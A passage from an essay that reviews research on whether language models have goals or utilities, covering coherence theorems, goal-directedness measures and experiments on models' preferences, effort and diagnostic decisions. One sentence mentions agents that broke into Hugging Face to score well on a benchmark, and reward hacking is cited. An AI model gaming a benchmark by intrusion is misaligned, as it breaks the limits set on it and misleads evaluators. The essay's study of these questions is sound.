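Grace replies that coherence can still push systems towards goals even if it doesn't strictly require them to have any. This is plausible for a system that already cares somewhat about outcomes, since inconsistent preferences about them would make it lose something it wants. Training can apply a similar pressure. If developers score an agent on whether it finishes a long task, versions that go round in circles will score worse, and training will tend to remove them. But in both cases, the argument can help explain why a system came to have its policy only if it includes a premise about what the system cares about or what its developers reward, because without one the twitching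 robot is as coherent as any other agent.

The essay *There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step, the claim that agents who fail to maximise expected utility must follow a strategy that some other strategy beats. It argues that none of the theorems people usually cite for this claim, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's, implies it. Those theorems show that preferences that obey the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but not that an agent who breaks an axiom will be worse off for it.

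Completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options or is indifferent between them, is the easiest axiom to violate without being exploitable. Suppose a woman has no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, and still has none when the Lisbon employer offers an extra €1,000. She isn't indifferent, because if she were, the extra money would have decided it. She could lose out by swapping the better Lisbon offer for Oslo and then swapping Oslo for the original Lisbon offer. But she can prevent this by never accepting an offer that is worse than one she has already turned down. Nobody can then exploit her, even though no utility function represents her preferences. An outsider could still fit a utility function to the jobs she actually takes, for the reason Dewey gave.

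### Different beliefs and utilities behind the same choices

Even when a utility function fits, it is rarely the only one that does. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies how to infer an agent's rewards from its policy when the rewards depend on what has happened so far. Although it assumes the whole policy is available, it describes the problem as ill-posed because several sets of rewards could make the same policy optimal.

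Savage's representation theorem derives a single probability function and a nearly unique utility function from an agent's preferences. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that this uniqueness depends on assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. He described an agent whose degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, so that a probability p becomes a belief of strength 9p + 1. If its belief in rain is 3.7, its belief in no rain is 7.3, and the two add up to 11, whereas probabilities would add up to 1. This agent subtracts 1 from each belief and divides by 9 before weighing its options, so it makes exactly the same choices as Savage's agent. The theorem therefore does not establish that an agent's beliefs are probabilities.

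An as-if reader can fairly say that Zynda's example only changes the scale, but other rewritings are harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent thinks rain has a probability of 25%, and a prize is worth 1 to it in any weather. A bet that pays the prize if it rains is worth 0.25 to the agent, and a bet on dry weather is worth 0.75. Suppose another agent thinks rain has a probability of 50%, but values the prize at 0.5 in the rain and 1.5 in dry weather. The same two bets are also worth 0.25 and 0.75 to this agent. The agents disagree about the probability of rain, but no bet for this prize would reveal the disagreement. Savage excluded the second agent by requiring an outcome to be worth the same in every state. The bet meant to separate the two models of the hospital's assistant relies on the same assumption.

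In 2011 Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued that representation theorems cannot establish what beliefs and utilities are. If we defined an agent's beliefs and utilities as the numbers such a theorem assigns, real people would have none, because they violate its axioms. Even when an agent obeys the axioms, the numbers may not match how confident it is or how strongly it wants things. The definition would also make it pointless to advise anyone to maximise expected utility, because anyone who obeyed the axioms would already be doing so. If beliefs and utilities are to explain choices, there must be evidence for them besides the fact that the choices can be represented this way.

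### Restricting utilities to outcomes

Dewey's construction works because the utility function refers to the system's own actions. One remedy is to let utilities depend only on outcomes, such as where the cheese ends up. Then no utility function over apples fits Sen's dinner guest, who takes the medium apple when offered three but the small one when offered only the medium and the small. The modeller also can't give the twitching robot the goal of twitching, if the only outcomes that count are ones the twitching doesn't affect.

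Limiting the form of the rewards has a similar effect. Suppose an agent meets two situations equally often, can go left or right in each, and earns a separate reward for each action. The value of a policy is then the sum of the values of its two actions, and this means that

value(left, left) + value(right, right) = value(left, right) + value(right, left)

Any of the four policies can be the best, but the two that do the same thing in both situations cannot both beat the two mixed ones, because the two pairs must have equal total rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* examines 12 strict rankings of the policies in a small environment and finds that reward functions can represent only six of them. So a claim about how a system ranks its policies can be wrong, although a claim about which one it ranks first cannot. An experimenter could test the ranking by blocking the top policy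 and seeing which one the system follows instead.

Outcomes are hard to define because actions leave traces in the world. If a full description of the world includes the position of the robot's arm at every moment, a utility function over states of the world can still reward each twitch, and so can be fitted to anything the robot does. To prevent this, a modeller must leave things out of the description, and may leave out something the agent cares about. For example, a chess player who wants to win without cheating cares about more than the final position on the board, and a programming agent that wants to pass its tests without tampering with them cares about more than the test results.

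The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule would let the dinner guest distinguish a polite choice from a greedy one, and it would stop a modeller from separating outcomes merely to save a theory. But the modeller must first judge which preferences are rational, and people may have no idea how to judge that for a trained network. Restricting utilities to outcomes makes them testable only if the modeller chooses the outcomes before looking at the behaviour, and for reasons that don't depend on it.

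### Preferring simple utility functions

Dewey's utility function is about as long as the policy it describes, because it contains the whole policy. The function a chess engine uses to score positions can be much shorter than a list of its moves. So perhaps a modeller should accept a utility function only if it is simple. *Active Reward Machine Inference* uses a similar criterion, defining a minimal set of rewards as one whose description has the fewest nodes. This is the same idea as treating compression as the mark of a real pattern.

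The preference for simplicity works well if the agent plans perfectly, but real agents make mistakes, and a modeller has to decide which actions are mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that simplicity alone is not enough to decide this. They split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the agent if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy.

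Consider a mouse that always runs away from cheese. At least three pairs fit it:

- The mouse dislikes cheese and plans perfectly.
- The mouse likes cheese and plans as badly as possible, always choosing the worst action for getting it.
- The mouse wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

Similar pairs exist for every policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that they are all close to the simplest possible. They measured complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any pair that fits the agent can be used to compute its policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each of the three pairs needs only that program and a few extra lines, whose length doesn't depend on the policy. For the perfect planner, the extra lines reward whatever the policy does and choose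 the action with the highest reward. For the worst planner, they penalise whatever the policy does and choose the action with the lowest reward. For the mouse that wants nothing, they ignore the reward and follow the policy.

The pair that correctly separates the agent's goals from its errors may well be longer, since it contains information that the policy doesn't. A modeller who always picks the simplest pair therefore has no reason to expect it to be the right one. More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the modeller knows what the agent would do in every situation.

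Different utility functions can fit the same behaviour, and the difference matters when an agent becomes better at planning. A chess engine that searches eight moves ahead might reject a queen sacrifice that wins in twelve. We could say that its utility function rewards only winning and it doesn't search far enough, or that it searches far enough and its utility function penalises losing the queen. A deeper search would lead it to play the sacrifice only on the first account. We can test this engine by reading its code or changing the search depth. With a large trained network, developers may not know whether it fails to pursue a goal because it lacks the goal or because it lacks the skill, and a more skilful successor might behave quite differently.

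People can still infer one another's goals despite this result, and they do so all the time, but they rely on many assumptions about how human beings reason and err. If a man curses after missing a train, we infer that he wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires some assumption about how the agent reasons, and that this assumption has to come from somewhere other than the observed policy.

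### Measuring how much a goal improves prediction

*Comment on Coherence arguments* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but suggests it overlooks that a system may look goal-directed when modelling it as a maximiser is *useful*, not merely possible. Several researchers have tried to measure this usefulness.

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues compared two kinds of description. A device follows a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it, but occasionally acts at random. Shorter descriptions of either kind start with more weight, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, given its behaviour.

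Suppose an object in a grid reaches the same square from many starting points. A device description specifies a direction for each region of the grid, while an agent description only names the square. If the agent description is ten bits shorter, it starts with odds of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, in its favour. An experimenter then puts up a wall, and the object pushes against it five times when it could have gone round. If the agent description assigns a 2.5% chance to any particular wrong move, it assigns these five a probability of 0.025⁵, or about one in 100 million. If the device description predicts them with certainty, the odds become about 100,000 to 1 that the object is a device.

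This test is demanding because the agent description has to beat a rival description. The test avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming in advance how agents plan. It may therefore classify an agent that makes the same mistake every time, like the chess engine with its limited search, as a device, or assign it the wrong goal. Xu and Rivera (2024) also note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids.

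Xu and Rivera's own measure is the probability of getting a policy by picking a goal at random and solving for a nearly optimal policy, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. In the earlier example, an agent can let itself be switched off or enter a room with three doors. It has six possible policies, since a policy specifies both whether the agent enters and which door it would take. If policies are picked at random, each has a probability of 1/6. If goals are picked at random, being switched off is best a quarter of the time, so each policy of entering and taking a particular door has a probability of 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The ratio is 1.5 for these policies and 0.5 for those that accept being switched off.

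An agent that wanted above all to be switched off, and arranged it efficiently, would therefore get a low score. The measure shows whether a policy suits many possible goals, not whether the system has one. Xu and Rivera similarly found that, in 10,000 small random environments, policies rated as more goal-directed tended to avoid staying put and to keep more states within reach.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed the most thoroughly worked-out measure, which they call maximum-entropy goal-directedness. They begin with a utility function and ask how well it predicts a system's behaviour. To turn the utility function into predictions, they assume that the system does well by it to some degree and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, this gives

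P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β describes how reliably the system pursues the utility. At 0 it chooses at random, at high values it almost always takes the best option, and at negative values it favours the worst. MacDermott and colleagues pick the β that predicts the system best. The score is the average improvement over guessing that every option is equally likely:

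score = highest average of [log P(action) − log(1 / number of options)]

Suppose an agent picks the higher-utility option of two with probability 0.9. If we predict that option with probability q, our average log score in bits is 0.9 log₂ q + 0.1 log₂(1 − q). This is highest when q is 0.9, at −0.47. Guessing (q = 0.5) gives −1. The agent's score is the difference, 0.53 bits, which equals 1 minus the entropy of its choice. MacDermott and colleagues do the same calculation for a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. They use natural logarithms and get 0.19, which equals 0.28 bits.

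| Probability of taking the better option | Score in bits | Score with natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |

The scores are symmetrical because β may be negative. An agent that nearly always avoids the better option is as predictable from the utility function as one that nearly always takes it. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable because neither result is likely to be an accident, and they suggest giving the score a minus sign when the agent does worse than chance. The sign would distinguish the two cases in the table, but we still couldn't tell whether a mouse that avoids cheese dislikes it or is bad at getting it.

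Dewey's construction applies to the measure unless the modeller leaves the system's own actions out of the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if utilities may depend on actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. Scoring a language model on how well it pursues the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. The modeller's choice of variables matters as much as Rajcic and Søgaard said. But once the modeller has chosen them, the score can be low, and a system cannot score above zero for anything it has no influence over.

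### Whether a high score is evidence of a cause

A high score is good evidence that the choices were not random. At 0.53 bits per choice, twenty choices provide about 10.6 bits on average, or odds of roughly 1,600 to 1 in favour of the utility hypothesis over coin-tossing. That is some reason to think something connects the system's behaviour to the outcome, but the connection need not be a goal, and the goal that scores best may not be the one that shaped the policy.

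Treating the utility function that best predicts an agent's behaviour as the explanation for it can identify the wrong goal, as an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows. They calculated the best policy for reaching a goal in a 4-by-10 grid while avoiding a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four in each of two directions. The policy's score for the actual goal fell, because more policies now did well and success was less impressive. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the one the policy had been built to maximise.

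The measure also has trouble distinguishing ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, its score for the second is at least as high as its score for the first. An agent working towards a result next week must therefore score at least as high for the state of the world tomorrow as for that result. They consider this useful, because a tester need not wait a week for evidence. But a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show that the agent wants that state for its own sake.

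A more basic problem is that the measure can give a habit the same score as the pursuit of a goal. Suppose the cheese is on the left 90% of the time. One mouse looks for the cheese and goes to it, but makes a mistake one time in ten. Another always turns left, wherever the cheese is. Each reaches the cheese 90% of the time, and each scores 0.53 bits, because the measure compares the utility hypothesis only with random choice. If an experimenter puts the cheese on each side equally often, the first mouse still scores 0.53 but the second scores 0.

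## Whether fitted utilities predict behaviour in new conditions

The mouse that looked for the cheese and the mouse that always turned left had earned the same score, but they behaved differently once the cheese was moved. Researchers can test fitted utilities in a similar way, by changing the conditions and checking whether the utilities still predict the system's choices. A summary needs to fit only the choices it was made from, but the claim that a system acts as it does because it values an outcome also implies predictions about what it will do when circumstances change.

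Utilities should predict behaviour in new conditions particularly well, because they are attached to outcomes rather than to the questions used to measure them. If a language model values saving rhinoceroses, this should affect which of two outcomes it picks, which charity it recommends, and perhaps how hard it works when its work could save one. But neither successful nor failed predictions would settle whether utilities explain the behaviour. Real causes operate only within a range, so predictions can fail outside it even if the utilities are real. Lucas's critique also left open the possibility that a summary with the right inputs still predicts correctly when conditions change, without describing anything inside the system.

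### Choices between pairs of outcomes

The best-known evidence that language models have utilities comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

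The answers varied somewhat, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², instead of a single number. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1, another outcome has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5. The formula then gives the parrot an 84% chance of being chosen. If the means were 2 apart, it would give about 98%.

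Unlike Dewey's construction, this model could easily have failed to fit. It has only 1,000 parameters to account for 124,750 pairs of outcomes, and it would fit badly if preferences were often circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. If a language model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would be circular. For the largest language models, the figure was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately for language models that scored higher on a broad multiple-choice exam, which Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability.

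More capable models also came closer to the expected-utility formula, in which the utility of a gamble, such as even chances of $100 and nothing, is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This held even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

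These results are strong evidence that the answers are not random, but they all come from the same kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues went a little further by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The format was different, but the models were still stating preferences about imaginary situations, and their answers had no consequences.

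Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. In larger models, these predictions accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The network therefore contains the information needed to rank the outcomes, though it may not use that information to choose. The probe might be picking up something correlated with the ranking, such as how favourably people tend to write about each outcome.

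From these results, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values look alarming. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they note that the model might deny this preference if asked outright. To get this rate, they fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people from each country, then found the numbers at which the utilities were equal. How worrying this is depends on whether the ranking affects what the model does outside the questionnaire.

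### How much the wording matters

A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to indicate indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue that such forced choices mix genuine preferences with other factors. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 51% and the other 49%. If the software always returns the more likely answer, it will return the same option every time, and the fitted utilities will show a strong preference.

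In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell examined surveys that researchers use to measure which cultures' values a language model shares. The results were unstable when the questions were presented differently. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others, and instructions to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects. They concluded that small choices of method can determine an evaluation's apparent results.

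Incidental details also affect choices between products. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model chose a premium option more than twice as often when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than for practical reasons. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%, which would take a rate of 20% to about 70%. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised it by 36%. People respond to such cues too, so this sensitivity does not show that models lack the kind of preferences people have.

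Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits in simple games about dividing money, and that their fitted dislike of inequality was stronger than people's in similar experiments. When the prompt hid the social context, the models' choices shifted towards maximising payoffs.

Some of these shifts are reasonable. A treat and a weekly shop are different purchases, and the reason for sharing equally may disappear if nobody is there to share with. A modeller can allow for this by counting the context as part of the outcome, but doing so after every failed prediction would make the model untestable, as with the Allais choices.

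### Preferred outcomes as rewards

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would do better work for outcomes they had said they preferred. They first repeated the paired choices with seven language models, asking about saving members of different religions, animals of different species and people from different countries, and about adopting various policies. They fitted separate utilities for each model and subject, holding back 5% of the pairs as a test. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. They were also orderly in other ways. For example, saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

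The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Zhou and Ackerman wrote two versions of each prompt that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes, making 8,400 comparisons in all.

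If the preferred outcomes had motivated the models, the entries written for those outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance, and had no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

A null result means little if the judges couldn't recognise better work or the models couldn't produce it. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed other parts of the prompt. In one test, both versions promised funding for a children's hospital, but one also stressed the importance of doing well. In another, one version called the model "world-class" at the task and the other called it "skilled". In a third, they compared a harmful outcome with a competition that offered no outcome, excluding refusals.

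| First version of the prompt | Second version | Share of comparisons the first version won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| preferred outcome | dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| exhortation | no exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "world-class" | "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The exhortation had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also made incident reports about 66 words longer on average. Offering a preferred outcome lengthened them by fewer than two words.

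Zhou and Ackerman considered several other explanations for the null result. Larger differences in utility did not reliably produce more wins, which suggests the problem was not that the outcomes differed too little. The models also do not seem to have been doing their best already, because the exhortation easily improved on entries written without it, while entries written for preferred outcomes did no better than those without it. Allowing the models to reason before writing essays made no difference, so a lack of time to consider the reward does not seem to explain the result either.

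### What the null result refutes

The experiment refutes the idea that a high fitted utility acts as a general motive, making these models do better work whenever the outcome is at stake. It is also good evidence against inferring such a motive from orderly choices. The confidence interval includes a small average effect, but not one close to the effect of a few encouraging sentences.

It does not refute the fitted utilities as a description of choices between outcomes, since they had just predicted over 94% of those. Nor do utilities alone determine how hard an agent should work. An agent should make an extra effort if

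(increase in the chance of winning) × (utility of the reward − utility of no reward) > cost of the effort

Suppose effort raises an agent's chance of winning a reward by 10 percentage points. If one reward has a utility of 3 and another a utility of 1, relative to no reward, the effort adds 0.3 to expected utility for the first and 0.1 for the second. The agent should make the effort only for the first reward if the effort's disutility is 0.2, for both if it is zero, and for neither if it is 0.5. An agent can therefore work equally hard for two rewards that have different utilities.

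The models in this experiment probably weren't already trying their hardest, because the exhortation showed that they could do better. It is harder to rule out that they avoid effort unless the outcome is worth it. The paired choices never involved effort, so they can't show how much effort an outcome is worth to a model. But anyone who defends the fitted utilities this way has to accept that they don't predict effort without a further measurement, which nobody has made.

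Expected utility also depends on beliefs. A model may care about saving a thousand people but not believe that an essay competition will save them. In an online discussion of the study, *do llms have desires*, a reader raised the question of the stakes but admitted that it is hard to keep an essay task realistic when human lives depend on it. The reply was that a more explicit scenario might reveal to the models what the experimenters wanted. The harmful outcomes did make the entries worse, which shows that the models did not simply ignore the promised consequences. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so a learned reaction to certain words might explain the effect.

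The result may also be specific to these preferences. Training rewards models for completing tasks and following instructions, not for funding causes such as giant panda conservation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried hard to score well on a benchmark, and a model could be persistent in seeking passing scores without working any harder for a preferred charity. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that they did not test the latest frontier models and that motives of this kind might appear in other settings.

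### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that models' preferences predicted some kinds of behaviour but not others. They used paired comparisons to derive five unnamed frontier models' preference rankings of 72 entities. For half of the entities, they also asked the models to rank them directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order.

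In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two entities to give money to, and their advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlation with their preferences was 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often to give donation advice when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

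However, preferences did not consistently predict effort. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages after being told that correct answers would help the user win money for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required a series of actions, preferences had no detectable effect in any model.

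The high correlations for advice are less impressive than they look, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are similar questions. Slama and colleagues point out that the prompt also described the decision as subjective, which might have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to refuse in line with their preferences.

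Even so, a correlation does not show that the preference caused the refusal. If the training text is positive about one charity and negative about another, a model may learn both to rank the second charity lower and to be cautious about recommending it. The ranking would predict the refusals without causing them. To rule this out, researchers would have to change a model's preference for a charity without changing anything else it has learned about the charity, and see whether the refusals changed.

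### From questionnaires to games

Preferences can also differ in whether they transfer from one setting to another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared three language models' answers to 15 preference tests (ten established and five newly designed) with their choices in three games. In each game, a model played against a partner, and the prompt disclosed the rule that partner followed. The players contributed to a shared fund in one game, tried to prevent a collective loss in another, and drew on a resource that could run out in the third. Their choices also had stated effects on the environment.

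The researchers used the same utility function for the tests and the games. It has weights for money, for the gap between the two players and for the environment, and an altruism parameter that divides the weight on money between the player and the partner. Suppose each token that a player puts into the fund costs 1, returns 0.6 to the player and gives 0.8 to the partner. Ignoring the gap and the environment, a player with altruism θ values the contribution at

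(1 − θ) × (0.6 − 1) + θ × 0.8

At θ = 0.5 this is 0.2, so the player should contribute. At θ = 0 it is −0.4, so the player should keep the token. The preference is the same in every game, but the action it favours depends on the rules.

Abels and colleagues also fitted the models' decision errors, such as looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action or choosing at random. Otherwise, a low contribution might look like selfishness when the player had just failed to plan. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that anyone inferring goals has to make such assumptions about error.

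Without any instructions about what to value, all three language models gave about equal weight to their own and the partner's money in the tests. In the games, their fitted altruism was close to zero and they gave the environment less weight. Utilities fitted to the tests consistently underestimated how much money the models would take for themselves in the final round, when they had no later rounds to plan for. But utilities fitted to one game still had some predictive value in the other games.

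Something the tests had missed therefore carried over between games. A selfish preference would explain this, and so would a habit of playing to win whenever the prompt describes a game. The two explanations predict different choices when the payoffs are the same but the prompt doesn't describe a game.

Instructions reduced the gap between tests and games but did not close it. Abels and colleagues told the language models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, and the fitted weights broadly followed the instructions. But when models were told to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight (where 1 means no weight on anything else) was 0.95 in the tests and 0.99 in the game about collective loss, but only 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. A developer who had checked the instruction only in the first two settings would have greatly overestimated the weight in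 the third.

### Changing beliefs and costs separately

A more demanding test is to change one part of the fitted model and predict what the system will then do. Such predictions assume modularity, meaning that each part can change without affecting the others, so they should fail if correcting a system's beliefs also changes its costs, or vice versa.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models decided whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or colic. They could answer yes, answer no or defer. In a separate query, the researchers asked for the probability that the patient had the condition, then found the costs that best explained the decisions given those probabilities.

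The option to defer gives the fitted model two thresholds instead of one. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 for yes, 1.2 for no and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. It should answer no below 12.5% and yes above 50%. Yamin and colleagues allowed for occasional departures from the option with the lowest expected loss, then counted how often the actual decision matched that option.

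They also asked the models to state the costs, for the diagnosis in general and for particular patients. The table shows how many decisions each set of costs accounts for.

| Model | Costs fitted to the decisions | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the particular patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
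| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

Stated costs are a poor guide to what these models do. But the comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose those to match the decisions. The researchers also asked the models what the relative costs *should* be, and a model may answer that sincerely without describing the costs it acts on. The fitted costs also need some caution, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero fits those decisions very well but reveals little about how a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

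Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. For each set of costs, the researchers predicted how much the models' total losses would fall, assuming that the instructed costs would replace the fitted ones and the models' beliefs would stay the same. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56, so the predictions were moderately good, accounting for about 31% of the variation. The costs implied by the new decisions usually moved towards the requested ones, but they often fell short or went too far, and sometimes moved the wrong way.

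Next, they left the costs out and gave the models the true probability for each patient. The fitted model predicted how much the decisions would improve if the true probabilities replaced the models' own estimates and the costs stayed the same. This time the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, so decisions tended to improve slightly less where the fitted model predicted more improvement. If a hospital's assistant behaved like this, a fitted model would not help predict the effect of correcting its risk estimates.

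The prediction failed because the new probabilities also changed how the models seemed to weigh the costs. Suppose each kind of error costs 1 and a model's fitted cost of deferring is 0.05. It should then defer whenever the probability of illness is between 5% and 95%. If it estimates 60% for a patient and is then told that the true figure is 80%, it should still defer. Answering yes instead would imply that its cost of deferring is now more than 0.2. Yamin and colleagues found that the models became more decisive once they were given probabilities, as if the cost of deferring had risen.

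The same thing happened when the models received their own probabilities from the earlier query. If they had already been basing their decisions on those probabilities, being told them again should not have changed their behaviour. Yet their implied costs changed substantially, and their decisions became more consistent, with 85% to 100% matching the refitted model. This suggests that the models had not been combining probabilities with costs as the fitted model described, and came closer to doing so once they were given a probability.

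Errors in measuring the beliefs are a less likely explanation. When added noise changed the stated probabilities by about 10% on average, the baseline cost ratios moved by at most 2.5%. Averaging five answers moved them by less than 2%. These checks rule out small random errors as the cause, but not the possibility that the stated probability has little to do with the decision.

Another possibility is that the models have separate beliefs and costs but the prompt changed both. Stating a probability corrects an estimate, and it may also suggest that the user wants a definite answer. In Woodward's terms, this would be a poor intervention because it changes more than one factor. Prompts about costs have a similar problem, because they shifted the models' stated probabilities more than repeating the question did, especially for DeepSeek and Llama. An intervention inside the network might separate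 the two factors better. But for people who can only use prompts, the fitted model still wrongly forecasts the effect of better information.

Yamin and colleagues report much higher correlations, 0.91 for the change in costs and 0.75 for the change in probabilities. They got these by refitting the costs to the decisions the AI models made after the change. A forecaster would not have those decisions, so neither figure measures how well the effect could be predicted. The figures do show that the same kind of formal model can describe the new behaviour with new costs. The 0.91 also suggests that the forecasts about costs went wrong mainly because the AI models did not fully adopt the costs they were given. But if a modeller has to find new costs every time the information changes, the old costs were not a stable cause of the decisions.

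### Consistent errors and scattered ones

When a fitted utility fails to predict what a system does, the system may be pursuing some other goal, or it may just be unreliable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates these possibilities by running a model on the same task many times and dividing its average error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The study defines a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half also has a squared error of 100, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between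 100 and 120 has an incoherence of 0.5, because bias and variance contribute equally to its error.

The longer the tested models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less in others. These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, because the models they tested gave one-letter answers to short questions. A model may rank outcomes consistently and still make different errors each time it attempts a long project.

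Neither consistent nor scattered errors show whether a system has a goal. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is consistently wrong but has no goal, while a weak chess player may try to win every game and lose each one through a different blunder. But when an agent's errors are scattered, a utility function that correctly describes its goal may predict only how often it will succeed over many runs, not what it will do in the next one.

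## Whether something inside the system plays the part the model gives it

Telling a language model the true probability that a patient was ill also changed how it seemed to weigh the consequences of errors. Prompts are therefore an imprecise way to change one part of a fitted model without changing the rest. Researchers with access to a network's internal activity can try to change a single quantity while keeping the input the same. They first have to find that quantity, then show that it does the job the formal model assigns to it and doesn't merely correlate with something else that does.

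### Three tests for an internal utility

If a network contains something that deserves to be called a utility, it should pass three tests:

- It predicts choices. Someone who reads the quantity for each option can tell which option the system will take, including options that played no part in finding the quantity.
- It shifts when preferences shift. If the system comes to prefer a different option, the readings change, even though the description of the options stays the same.
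- Changing it changes choices. If a researcher raises it for one option from outside, the system takes that option more often.

Prediction alone is a weak test, because probes like those of Mazeika and colleagues might have picked up how favourably people write about each outcome rather than what the model prefers. The other two tests help to remove that doubt. One checks whether the quantity changes when a single model's preference does, since what people write about the outcome stays the same. The other raises the quantity from outside, which is an intervention in Woodward's sense.

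### A direction for preference

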